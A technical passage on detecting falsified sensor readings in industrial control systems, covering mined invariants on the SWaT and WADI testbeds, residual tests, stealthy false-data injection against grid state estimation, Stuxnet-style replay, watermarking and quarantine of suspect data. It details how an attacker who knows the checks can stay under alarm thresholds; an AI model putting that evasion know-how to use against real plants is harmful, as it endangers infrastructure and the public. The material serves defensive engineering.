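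Language models can read those drawings and the text around them. In Abshari, Shi and colleagues' *INVARLLM* (2024), a model receives a plant's documentation and lists its devices, summarises each process, groups the measurements that physics should connect, and proposes equations. It has to leave the coefficients open and discard any equation whose units do not match. For a tank it might propose

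*dL/dt* = *c₁F*in − *c₂F*out

where *L* is the level and the *F*s are flows. Five models together proposed 80 different equations for one water plant and 74 for another.

Models also produce wrong equations, so the researchers tested each one against clean data. They calculated both sides of the equation over time and scored how strongly the two depended on each other. For the first plant's raw-water tank, the equation with inflow and outflow scored 0.56. The equation with outflow alone scored 0.348, below the cut-off of about 0.38, so they rejected it. The tests left 38 equations for the first plant and 12 for the second.

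The data can also mislead this filter. When Abshari and colleagues tested the two pumps behind that tank separately, the second showed no link to the level, so they called it redundant. But it is the standby pump from the attack that Nijsse and colleagues describe. A pump that rarely runs will look irrelevant in any clean record, however important it is when it does run. It would be safer to use the drawings to choose which devices belong in a rule, and the data only to set the coefficients and tolerances.

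A language model is far less suitable as the detector. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a test in which a language model monitoring a whole water plant needed more memory than a 96-gigabyte computer had. On smaller parts of the plant, it raised alarms almost constantly. In contrast, once a model has proposed an equation, checking it takes only a few multiplications.

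### Predictions that remember

The tank balance uses only two successive levels. A state estimator keeps a running estimate *x̂* of the true level, so its residuals also reflect earlier readings. At each step it adds the predicted rise *u* to the last estimate, compares the result with the new reading *y*, and moves part of the way towards the reading:

*rₖ* = *yₖ* − (*x̂ₖ₋₁* + *uₖ*)

*x̂ₖ* = *x̂ₖ₋₁* + *uₖ* + *g rₖ*

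The gain *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the latest reading. With *g* = 0.2, the frozen level in the table gives residuals of −10, −18 and −24.4 mm in the first three minutes and eventually −50 mm, while the plain balance's residual stays at −10 mm. With *g* = 1, the estimate jumps to the latest reading, so the two methods give the same residuals.

With a low gain, even a harmless sensor error can produce a large residual. If the flow meters overstate the rise by 1 mm a minute, the residual settles at −5 mm, beyond the 3 mm tolerance. The engineer therefore has to set the tolerance from this estimator's residuals on clean data.

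For a plant with many sensors, the estimate becomes a list of quantities and the coefficients become matrices. In Ahmed and Zhou's notation, the plant follows

*xₖ₊₁* = *Axₖ* + *Buₖ* + *vₖ*

*yₖ* = *Cxₖ* + *ηₖ*

where *x* is the true state, *u* the commands to pumps and valves, *y* the readings, and *v* and *η* random disturbances in the process and the measurements. (*A* is now a matrix, not the area of the tank.) In normal operation the residuals average zero and have a known covariance Σ, a table of how much each one varies and how they vary together. A test then asks whether the latest residuals still fit that description.

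The chi-squared test combines the residuals into one number,

*z* = *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*

which for a single sensor is just the squared residual divided by its normal variance. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, standard tables give the limit for any rate of false alarms. For two sensors and one false alarm in a thousand readings, it is 13.8.

Suppose two level sensors hang in the same tank. Their residuals each have a standard deviation of 1 mm, with a correlation of 0.9 because waves raise both readings at once. If both sensors read 2 mm too high, *z* is 4.2, which is too low to trigger an alarm. If one reads 2 mm too high and the other 2 mm too low, *z* is 80, which does trigger one. A separate limit of three standard deviations on each sensor would have accepted the readings in both cases.

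This test still judges one moment at a time. The cumulative sum that finds slow drift in a single sensor works on these residuals too, and one version of it ignores their signs:

*S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*)

After an alarm, *S* returns to zero. In this version the allowance *b* must exceed the average size of a clean residual, which is 0.8 mm for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm. With *b* = 1.5 mm and a threshold of 10 mm, a residual of 3 mm at every reading, which a 4 mm limit on single readings would never catch, adds 1.5 mm to *S* each time and raises the alarm at the seventh reading.

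Ignoring the signs also catches errors that alternate between +3 and −3 mm, which largely cancel in the signed version. But the signed version can use a smaller allowance, and it detects an error faster when the error always has the same sign. With an allowance of 0.5 mm, it would have raised the alarm at the fifth reading. A plant can run both versions.

### What the rules caught at SWaT, WADI and HAI

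Much of the evidence on invariants comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore that researchers built so they could attack it. It cleans about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages: intake, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination, reverse osmosis and backwash, which flushes the filters. Its best-known dataset has 51 columns of sensor readings and device states, recorded every second for eleven days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers carried out 36 attacks in the other four. Its companion, WADI, is a water distribution network with more than 120 sensors and devices. The WADI dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. A third testbed, HAI, combines a boiler, a steam turbine and water treatment with a simulated power station.

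Nijsse and colleagues counted an attack as covered if more than 1 per cent of its rows, sampled every five seconds, broke at least one rule. They treated each unbroken run of attack rows as one attack, which gave 35 attacks in SWaT and 14 in WADI. The table shows their results alongside those of other work on invariants.

| Source | Testbed and rules | Attacks caught | What counted as caught |
|---|---|---|---|
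| Nijsse and colleagues | SWaT, 5 mined rules | 12 of 35 | Over 1% of rows break a rule |
| Nijsse and colleagues | SWaT, 9 mined rules | 20 of 35 | Over 1% of rows break a rule |
| Nijsse and colleagues | WADI, 7 mined rules | 3 of 14 | Over 1% of rows break a rule |
| Abshari and colleagues | SWaT, 38 equations | 29 of 36 | Any overlap between an alarm and the attack |
| Abshari and colleagues | WADI, 12 equations | 13 of 15 | Any overlap between an alarm and the attack |

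On HAI, the miner found no pump rules and only three weak balances. These flagged nothing in HAI's test data, including data that the researchers had deliberately scrambled. Boilers and turbines obey physical laws just as tanks do, but this miner does not search for energy balances, and HAI's clean record contained almost no pump or valve switching to learn from.

The increase from 12 to 20 on SWaT is not an independent test result, because Nijsse and colleagues chose the new settings after seeing what the old ones had missed. The five-rule set missed a backwash attack that drained water for nearly ten hours. They then relaxed their settings, for instance by accepting tank equations that explained only 40 per cent of the variation, and the attack violated one of the added balances in 89 per cent of its rows. The nine rules cover 82 per cent of all attack rows, up from 10 per cent, but this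 one attack accounts for about 63 per cent of the rows. Without it, coverage is roughly 53 per cent.

Short attacks can also count as covered by accident, because in an attack with fewer than 100 rows a single violation exceeds 1 per cent. The nine rules flag 0.36 per cent of rows from normal operation, so if those flags fell at random, 99 such rows would have a 30 per cent chance of containing at least one. The flags probably cluster, which makes the chance smaller, but a few of the 20 attacks may count as covered only because of ordinary noise. At the same rate, the rules flag about 62 rows on a normal day, so an operator could not treat every broken rule as an emergency.

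Geumhwan Cho's 2026 audit, cited by Nijsse and colleagues, found that mined invariants flagged 13 to 16 of the 36 SWaT attacks. This range falls between the results for the five rules and the nine rules, which suggests that the figure of 12 was not just due to an unusually poor set of rules.

The much higher figures for INVARLLM come from a more generous way of counting. Its detector fits each equation to a sliding window of data and raises an alarm when the fit suddenly gets worse. That happens when a window contains both normal and falsified data, so the method can detect the start and end of a long attack but not the middle. Abshari and colleagues report no false alarms, because each of the 22 alarm periods on SWaT overlapped an attack. But there were 29 attacks, so some shared an alarm. The method flagged 22 per cent of the attack time, and 57 per cent of the seconds it flagged lay outside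 any attack. An operator might well be satisfied with one alarm near each attack, but these results do not show that INVARLLM's equations cover twice as much as mined rules do.

Detectors that learn normal behaviour without explicit physical rules also detect many attacks. *A Causality-Inspired Approach for Anomaly Detection in a Water Treatment Testbed* reports that its method detected 32 of 36 attacks, while two earlier methods detected 31 and 24. Such detectors can respond to any unusual pattern, whereas an invariant responds only when its own equation fails. The advantage of an invariant is that its alarm identifies the pump or tank concerned.

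Low coverage does not always mean that false readings got through. Some of the SWaT attacks send false commands to equipment. If someone stops both pumps that drain a tank, the flow meter correctly reads zero and the level sensor correctly shows the tank filling. An input integrity test should pass this data because the readings are accurate. The tank's ordinary high-level alarm should detect the danger.

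### Flows that nobody measures

Most missed attacks escape detection for the simpler reason that no rule covers the part of the plant they affect. In a live exercise described in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest on Industrial Control Systems* (2018), invariants detected 10 of 18 attacks. Six of the eight missed attacks had not disturbed the process when observation ended. The misses also included an attack involving the backwash stage and one on the water's chemistry, neither of which the rules covered.

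Chemical sensors are hard to use in these checks because a useful rule needs steady readings. Between SWaT's attack-free week and its four days of attacks, the chemical sensors drifted by up to 18 times their normal spread as reagents ran low and probes got dirty. Nijsse and colleagues therefore excluded them from rule mining.

The tank from the worked example shows why a missing meter matters. Suppose the outlet supplies households whose unmeasured use varies from 0 to 3 m³ an hour. With 2.4 m³ an hour flowing in, the true level could rise by up to 20 mm a minute or fall by up to 5. The frozen level reading now passes the check, because the households could be using exactly 2.4 m³ an hour. An outlet meter would restore the alarm, but better mining software or a longer clean record would not, because the unmeasured outflow could explain any change in that range.

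WADI has this problem throughout. Consumers' demand is unmetered, so the miner found seven pump and valve rules but no reliable tank balance. When Nijsse and colleagues multiplied the flow readings by 1.3 and left the tank levels unchanged, the rules caught every altered batch on SWaT but missed 23.5 per cent of them on WADI.

An operator can find these gaps before any attack by mining clean records for rules, listing the rules that each reading appears in, and looking for readings that appear in none. Those readings need a new meter, a duplicate sensor or closer supervision. The ones that also rank high among the inputs that can cause a wrong decision should come first.

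At the flood barrier, that reading is the town's river level. A strict water balance for the river isn't possible because nobody measures the streams, drains and groundwater that join it between the upstream gauge and the town. Adding two level gauges in the town and taking the median of the three would cost less than metering every stream. The gauges should be of different types, such as an underwater pressure sensor and a radar pointing down from a bridge, so that mud does not affect all of them. Each also needs its own location and connection, so that one person on the quay can't reach two at once. Someone would then have to falsify two gauges instead of one, and the upstream gauge would rank first.

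## What an attacker who knows the checks can still do

Operators should assume that an attacker knows their checks. Limits, equations and tolerances appear in manuals and control programs, and anyone who has worked at a plant may remember them. An attacker with this knowledge sends only false readings that will pass, so operators should judge a check more by how much harm an attacker can do without setting off an alarm than by the share of past attacks it caught.

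### Errors small enough to pass

The tank's cumulative-sum test subtracts an allowance *b* from the size of each residual and adds up what is left. If *b* is 0.5 mm and an attacker makes each reading exactly 0.5 mm lower than predicted, nothing is left to add and the sum stays at zero. The errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous reported level, which is already false. With a reading every five seconds, there are 720 readings in an hour, after which the reported level can be 360 mm below the real one.

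The attacker can also use up the alarm threshold *h* once, at the start. After *n* readings, the largest undetected error is therefore

*h* + *nb*

With a threshold of 10 mm, that comes to 370 mm after an hour. Halving the threshold would reduce the total by only 5 mm, whereas halving the allowance would reduce it by 180 mm. A limit of 4 mm on single readings, with no cumulative sum, would allow 4 mm at every reading, or 2.88 m in an hour.

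A state estimator slows the drift. With a gain *g* of 0.2, the estimate moves by only a fifth of each false residual, so the same attack produces an error of about 72 mm in an hour. But a lower gain also makes the residuals from harmless errors larger. If the flow meters overstate the rise by *δ* per reading, residuals reach *δ*/*g* even without an attack, so the allowance *b* must be at least that large. The attacker can then move the reported level by *g* × *b* per reading, which is at least *δ*, the meters' own error, whatever the gain.

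In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) use this reasoning to compare detectors. They assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold. For each threshold, they calculate how far the attacker can move a chosen quantity per unit of time without raising an alarm. They then run the detector at the same threshold on attack-free data and calculate the average time between false alarms. Plotting the two numbers against each other shows how much damage each detector still permits at a given rate of false alarms.

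One experiment tested such an attacker on a water treatment testbed where the controller closes a tank's inlet at 0.8 m and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. Limits on single readings let the attacker overflow the tank unless the limits were so tight that they caused frequent false alarms. A cumulative sum prevented the overflow at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, or more than eight a day. That average comes from only about three alarms, because the attack-free data covered just eight hours.

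A better model of the process also slows the attacker. In another stage of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the filters. This took less than three minutes against a linear model but more than five against a detailed nonlinear one. Urbina and colleagues found no model that could prevent it indefinitely.

A slower attack can last for days. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulate a chemical reactor in which an attacker lowers the level readings by a slowly growing amount. The controller keeps adding liquid until the reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins, and a chi-squared test raises no alarm. The researchers propose an early warning based on whether an attacker could push the reactor from its present state into an unsafe one before the detector raised an alarm. The reported level may be false, so the calculation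 uses a range that should contain the true level. A warning gives staff a reason to save controller data and check the reactor by other means, although it does not mean that an attack is under way.

For the tank, the simplest protection is a float switch wired directly to the inlet valve. It closes the valve at a fixed height however slowly the false reading drifts, provided the attacker can't reach the switch. A technician's visual check once per eight-hour shift would not be enough, because the error could exceed the height of the tank between readings.

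### False readings that obey the equations

All the attacks above leave a small residual. Some false readings leave none, however large the error. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for the method that grid control centres use to work out the state of the network from their meters. In its linear form, the readings are

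*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities, *z* the list of *m* meter readings and *e* the measurement errors. The matrix *H* describes how the readings depend on the unknowns, which follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre estimates the state as

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

where *W* gives accurate meters more weight. It raises an alarm if the residual *z* − *Hx̂* is too large.

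Now let the attacker choose any list of errors *c* and add *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

because (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*WH* cancels to 1. The new residual is

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is exactly the old one. The estimate is wrong by *c*, and a tighter tolerance makes no difference.

In a simple example, two metered pipes carrying 10 and 20 m³ an hour join, and a third meter measures the total of 30. If an attacker changes the readings to 15, 20 and 35, they still add up. Protecting one of the three meters from falsification does not prevent this, because the attacker can still change the other two consistently.

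| Protected meters | A change that still adds up (first flow, second flow, total) |
|---|---|
| None | +5, 0, +5 |
| Total | +5, −5, 0 |
| First flow | 0, +5, +5 |
| Second flow | +5, 0, +5 |
| Any two of the three | None |

In general, protecting a set of meters blocks this attack if those meters could determine all the unknowns on their own. That takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, in the right places. The attacker often needs to control far fewer. In a simulated grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that 10 meters were usually enough to give one chosen unknown a chosen error. Full protection would take about 300 meters, roughly one per junction.

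The attacker must know *H*, which changes whenever the operator switches lines for maintenance, and be able to alter the right meters, many of which are in guarded substations. An attacker who knows only part of the grid can be easier to catch than one who knows nothing about it. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a 14-junction grid in which an attacker with partial knowledge was the easiest to catch, because the attack made large changes that were inconsistent with each other.

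The linear equations are only an approximation. When Hoque and colleagues used the full equations, attacks designed with the linear model set off the alarm unless the attacker knew between half and all of the layout. An attack designed with the full equations shifted one voltage angle by 4° and left the alarm statistic at 43.6, the same as without an attack. A grid with 118 junctions gave the same result. This attack also requires knowing the grid's current state, because the false readings depend on it in the full model, whereas *Hc* in the linear model does not.

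Operators can detect some attacks without new meters by checking whether the grid's estimated values vary together as they have in the past. The estimator for the 14-junction grid has 27 unknowns, but in normal operation they vary in only about six independent ways. A false change to one angle usually breaks this pattern. Hoque and colleagues compared a test for such breaks with one for sudden departures from the recent trend. When the false angle grew by 0.02° per step, the trend test caught 10 per cent of attacks and the pattern test caught all of them. On the larger grid, the tests caught 14 and 48 per cent respectively. Those runs lasted only 40 steps, so the false angle could not exceed 0.8°, and a longer attack might have been easier to catch. The simulations also used synthetic electricity demand. An attacker who coordinates changes to many readings can still follow the normal pattern.

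### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Detecting a false reading is easier than recovering the true value. Suppose the three pipe meters read 15 and 20 for the two branches and 30 for the total. At least one meter must be wrong, but it could be any of them. The true branch flows could be 10 and 20, or 15 and 15, or they could be 15 and 20 with a true total of 35. Each explanation requires only one false meter, and no calculation from these readings can determine which explanation is correct.

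The matrix *H* determines how many false sensors the checks can handle. Let *d* be the smallest number of readings that must change to produce a consistent set with a different state. With exact readings, the checks can always detect up to *d* − 1 false sensors, but they can always recover the true state only if fewer than *d*/2 are false. If half of those *d* readings are false, the full set is identical to the one that would result if the other state were true and the other half were false.

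| Sensors | *d* | False sensors always detected | False sensors from which the truth is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vanes measuring one angle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two flow meters and a meter of the total | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three gauges measuring one river level | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two meters on each pipe and one on the total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With *m* sensors and *n* unknowns, *d* is never more than *m* − *n* + 1. So no method can guarantee to detect more than *m* − *n* false sensors, or to recover from more than half that number. Liu and colleagues prove the detection limit by showing that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always carry out an undetectable attack.

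Real systems usually fall far short of these maximums. In the grid with 300 junctions, some consistent attacks need only four meters. If two of those four are false, the control centre can't rule out that the false ones are actually the other two. Trying every combination to find the false meters also takes a lot of computing, since there are about 66 billion ways to choose four meters out of 1,122.

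Using past readings can help, because an hour of readings from a sensor may give more information than a single one. With this history, the state can be recovered despite *s* false sensors only if removing any 2*s* sensors would leave enough to determine it. Noise always makes the problem worse, because errors within the tolerance go undetected.

If two of the three river gauges at the flood barrier give matching false readings, the median is false too, but the third gauge's reading still differs. The program should report the gap between the readings as well as the median, because the median alone would hide that warning.

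### Replayed recordings and secret signals

An attacker who doesn't know *H* can still replay a recording of normal operation, which also satisfies the equations. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by making them spin at abnormal speeds. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), Stuxnet first recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and then replayed them in a loop during the attack, so that alarm programs and control-room staff detected nothing wrong.

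A program looking for exact repeats could have caught such a short loop, because random noise never repeats exactly for 21 seconds. It would not catch a long recording played once. Timestamps and counters stop replays on the network, but Stuxnet had taken over the controllers themselves, as Ahmed and Zhou describe. A hijacked controller can put old values into new messages with valid signatures and current timestamps.

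Another defence, called physical or dynamic watermarking, is to disturb the process slightly in a way the attacker can't predict and check that the sensors show the effect. For example, the tank's inlet pump normally adds 20 mm of water a minute. Each minute, the control program secretly picks a number *e*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has the pump add 20 + *e* mm instead. It then predicts the new level from its own commands rather than from the flow meters, because the attacker may be replaying those too.

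If the level reading is genuine, it contains the effect of *e*, and the residual is only random noise. A recording instead contains the effect of some earlier choice *e*′, so the residual becomes

*r* = *e*′ − *e* + noise

The program multiplies each residual by *e* and averages the results. The average tends towards 0 for genuine readings and towards −1 for a replay. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the average of 25 genuine results has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a value near −1 is clear evidence of a replay.

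This takes 25 minutes, and the tank takes 40 to overflow. If the program varied the water by only 0.5 mm, the same certainty would take 100 minutes, which is too late. A stronger signal speeds up detection but makes control less steady. In an example in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), the signal adds 40 per cent to a score that combines deviations from the target with the effort of correcting them.

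The form of the signal also affects control quality and detection speed. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) compares random noise with a signal made from time delays, on a system with two flow pumps. Noise raised the control cost by 32 per cent, from 0.7907 to 1.0415. Delays raised it by only 10 per cent, to 0.8712, and the replay was detected faster. Azzam and colleagues warn that the loss of control quality may still be unacceptable where safety is critical.

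The method works only while the random part of the command stays secret. Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that an attacker who controls a sensor but does not know this random part cannot distort the readings much without being detected. An attacker who can read the commands can calculate their effect and add it to the recording.

The system must also have something it can safely disturb. The town can't add a little water to the river to test its gauges, so it has to rely on securing the devices and on random numbers that each gauge signs with its reading. Most watermarking methods also need an explicit model of the process and a small number of measurements. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the idea to machines that steer by camera, using a model that learns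 how the images should change after each command.

Sometimes the false readings reach only the operators' screens while the controllers exchange different values, so a monitoring program can compare the two. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts readings from copies of the controllers' network traffic. At the SWaT water plant, over 95 per cent of the messages that carry readings or device states travel between controllers and never reach the operators' records. Adding the recovered values improved existing attack detectors in four scenarios. This helps only if the true values still appear in unencrypted traffic on the network.

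### Learned detectors against attackers who adapt

Some plants use machine learning to detect attacks, which avoids writing equations by hand. But an attacker can search for inputs that the detector misclassifies. Hoque and colleagues measured the effect of such inputs on a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model was trained on recordings of a small power system in normal operation and under five types of attack. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector.

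| Attacker | F1 before retraining | F1 after retraining on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | – |
| Tries random changes to physical measurements | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Adapts changes to the detector's answers | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Also changes network measurements | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Each change was at most a tenth of a measurement's normal spread, and random changes did much less damage than deliberate ones. However, the attacker edited the detector's inputs directly, without having to obey the physics of the grid, so the two lowest scores are a worst case. The 0.96 is too high because neighbouring half-second samples from the same recording appeared in both the training and the test data. When the researchers trained on earlier data and tested on later data, the score fell to 0.88.

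They also tested an attacker who had to obey the grid equations. On the simulated 14-junction grid, the attacker searched among changes of the form *Hc* for those that a learned detector rated least suspicious. The detector caught only 26 per cent of the false readings. Retraining it on such attacks raised this to 53 per cent but slightly lowered its accuracy when nobody was attacking.

Another defence adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the results by vote. This raised the F1 score against the adapting attacker from 0.67 to 0.80, but it also flagged 9.1 per cent of normal samples, or about eleven false alarms a minute at two samples a second.

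A related method, from *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026), calculates a distance within which it mathematically guarantees that no change to a series of readings can alter the detector's verdict, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. Its distance measure allows for small shifts in timing, which older guarantees handle badly. Under attacks that exploit such shifts, the method improved F1 by up to 18.7 per cent over an older certified defence. But the guaranteed distance shrinks to zero when the readings vary too much within a short time. The guarantee also covers only the detector's verdict, so an engineer still has to work out whether a false reading within that distance could do harm.

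A detector can be retrained for as long as someone keeps finding new attacks. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a program that searches for ways to disrupt a plant and a detector that learns from the attacks it misjudges. The trained detector caught 89 of 103 new attacks on a simulated chemical plant and 38 of 44 on a robotic arm. The search program used a model of the plant to look for unsafe states, and did not specifically look for attacks that the finished detector would miss. The results are therefore better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than about an attacker who has studied the detector.

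Retraining a detector does not help if its inputs contain no evidence of the attack. Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on real traffic from electrical substations, using the types, sizes and timing of messages but not the values inside them. It caught 98 per cent of attacks that blocked reports and 87 per cent of replays, but only 11 per cent of attacks that changed a value. To catch the rest, it would have to read the values and compare them with the physical state of the grid.

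## Deciding what to do with a suspect reading

When a check flags a reading, the system usually has to act before anyone can find out whether the reading is false. It can accept the reading, give it less weight, quarantine it and use a substitute, quarantine it and fall back to a simpler rule, or stop. Quarantining a reading means keeping it out of decisions and training but saving it for review.

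### Comparing the costs

Some flagged readings cannot change the decision. On the flood barrier's example day, the other four inputs add 1.20 m to the predicted peak, so the barrier should close if the river in the town stands at 2.30 m or higher. If the town gauge drops from 2.60 to 2.50 m in a minute, the new reading is suspect, but the barrier should close whether or not the reading is correct. A drop to 2.00 m would matter, because accepting it would keep the barrier open.

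Let *q* be the probability that the flagged reading is false, *F* the cost of acting on a false reading and *T* the cost of ignoring a true one. Rejecting the reading is cheaper on average if

*qF* > (1 − *q*)*T*

Since most flags are false alarms, *q* may be only 1 per cent, and rejecting a reading is then worthwhile only if *F* is more than 99 times *T*. Suppose a flood costs the town €5 million and a needless closure costs €20,000 in delayed ships. For a suspiciously low level, *F* is 250 times *T*, so the town should reject the reading if there is more than about a 0.4 per cent chance that it is false. For a suspiciously high level the costs are reversed, and the town should act on the reading unless it is more than 99.6 per cent sure that it is false. The same test on the same gauge should therefore lead to different actions depending on whether the reading is suspiciously low or high.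 Someone could exploit this by faking high levels to close the barrier repeatedly, but each closure would cost the town €20,000, far less than a flood.

| Choice | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The flag is probably a false alarm and an error would do little harm | A real falsification takes full effect |
| Accept with less weight | Many other readings bear on the same quantity | Several false readings that agree can still shift the result |
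| Quarantine and substitute | The decision cannot wait and a good estimate exists | The estimate gets worse with time |
| Quarantine and use a simpler rule | The model needs the missing reading, but a cruder rule does not | The rule may depend on the same faulty source |
| Stop | The system can stop safely and delay is cheap | Stopping may itself do harm |

A system fails closed if it stops acting after a failure, and fails open if it carries on. These terms are confusing at a flood barrier, because a program that fails closed may leave the gate open. The town should instead write down which position the gate takes after each kind of failure.

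Stopping was safe for the redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX, because pilots can fly without it. It was less safe for the robotaxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. The vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but there were so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It did not publish how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the local fleet at about 1,000 and warned that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped vehicles could block emergency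 crews.

Human review can fail when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. When one power cut causes all the requests, recognising that helps more than hiring reviewers. Waymo is now sending its vehicles information about regional outages so that they can cross with fewer checks. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to fix if remote staff handle each vehicle separately. If a storm causes 150 weather stations to be flagged, their operator should likewise review the flags as one event.

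### Giving a suspect reading less weight

Weather services have so many overlapping readings that they can let a doubtful one count for less. A common rule, named after the statistician Peter Huber, measures the residual *r* in standard deviations and sets the weight to

1 if |*r*| ≤ *c*, and *c*/|*r*| if |*r*| > *c*

With *c* = 1, a reading five standard deviations from the forecast gets a weight of 0.2. Its pull on the estimate, the weight times the residual, is therefore 1, the same as for a reading one standard deviation away. With a cut-off at five standard deviations instead, a reading just inside the limit would have about five times that pull, while one just outside would have none.

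The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used to reject readings more than about five standard deviations from its short-range forecast. Near the centre of a violent storm, however, the forecast itself may be wrong. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) describes the case of the storm Martin, which reached France on 27 December 1999. ECMWF's later reconstruction of that day's weather rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa, although a manual analysis found all the French readings correct. The reconstruction placed the storm too far east. When the researchers used Huber weights, which reduce the influence of outlying readings instead of rejecting them, every station kept at least 16 per cent of its full weight and the centre moved west, in line with the readings.

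The gain was smaller for Lothar, which had struck the day before. The lowest measured pressure was 962.4 hPa, but the reconstruction gave 978.0. The new weights lowered this only to 976.9, and a finer grid brought it to 974.3, so most of the error had other causes. In three months of tests in 2008, forecasts improved slightly in the Northern Hemisphere and stayed about the same in the Southern.

ECMWF adopted the weights in September 2009 and moved the rejection limit to about 15 standard deviations, which still removes absurd values such as a temperature of absolute zero. In a six-week comparison, the share of pressure readings from land stations that were rejected fell from 0.58 to 0.19 per cent, while the share given less than a quarter of full weight rose from 0.11 to 0.42 per cent. The system therefore rejected or heavily down-weighted about as many readings as before, but more of them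 still contributed. The version in use since May 2026 keeps the method. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation Cy50r1 Part 1 Observations* lists the Huber settings among the data stored with the readings, and *IFS Documentation Cy50r1 Part 2 Data Assimilation* shows a quality-control weight multiplying each reading's residual.

Giving suspect readings a smaller weight works badly when a source is wrong all the time. From March to May 2007, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above zero with a minus sign, so 10 °C arrived as −10 °C. Thousands of such readings bias the result even at a small weight, so it is better to exclude the source until someone repairs it. An isolated station with a constant error is also dangerous, because it has no neighbours to outweigh it. Someone who controls 20 stations can push the result in one direction even if the influence of each station is limited, because the errors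 add up.

### What a working quarantine records

For persistent problems, ECMWF keeps a list of stations that its forecasts ignore. ECMWF's *Interpretation of data selection information* explains that analysts review the list every month and test proposed changes in model experiments before making them. New stations start on the list and stay there until analysts have assessed their quality. Dahoui describes an automatic warning system that grades each anomaly by severity; scientists then look for the cause and decide whether to act. A monthly review suits a service with thousands of other stations, but it is too slow for an industrial tank that may overflow within the hour.

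A station on ECMWF's exclusion list may be accurate. It may be listed because it sits in a deep valley that the global model's grid is too coarse to represent. ECMWF therefore warns other services to use the list with caution. A quarantine record needs to state both the reason for an exclusion and the use it applies to.

The record below is for the tank whose level reading froze at 600 mm in the earlier example.

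| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw data | The signed messages from 06:01 onward, unchanged |
| Failed test | Water balance, version 3: residual −10 mm, tolerance 3 mm |
| Excluded from | Inlet control, overflow forecast, training data |
| Substitute | Estimate from the flow meters, starting from 600 mm at 06:00 |
| Recomputed | Hourly mean, rate of rise, overflow forecast |
| Owner | Shift engineer; deputy: instrument technician |
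| Outcome | Rejected at 09:40 by the technician; cause: damaged cable |

Keeping the raw data lets the engineer reverse a mistake, and recording the test and its version lets them find every other reading that a badly set tolerance excluded. The exclusion may have to start before the first flag, because a fault can begin earlier, as it did with the soil probe at Eufaula.

Removing a reading from the database does not remove its effects. If a false peak set the day's maximum, the maximum stays wrong until the program recalculates it, and so do any stored predictions that used it. The program needs a record of which readings each feature and prediction used. It cannot undo an action such as opening a valve, but it can list the actions that depended on the reading for the engineer to check.

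Miceli and colleagues recommend that every automated function at Fermilab have a primary and a secondary owner responsible for maintenance and urgent problems. A quarantine also needs two such owners, because a flag that nobody is responsible for can stay open for months. The owner should also record the reason for releasing a reading, because releasing false data does as much harm as never flagging it.

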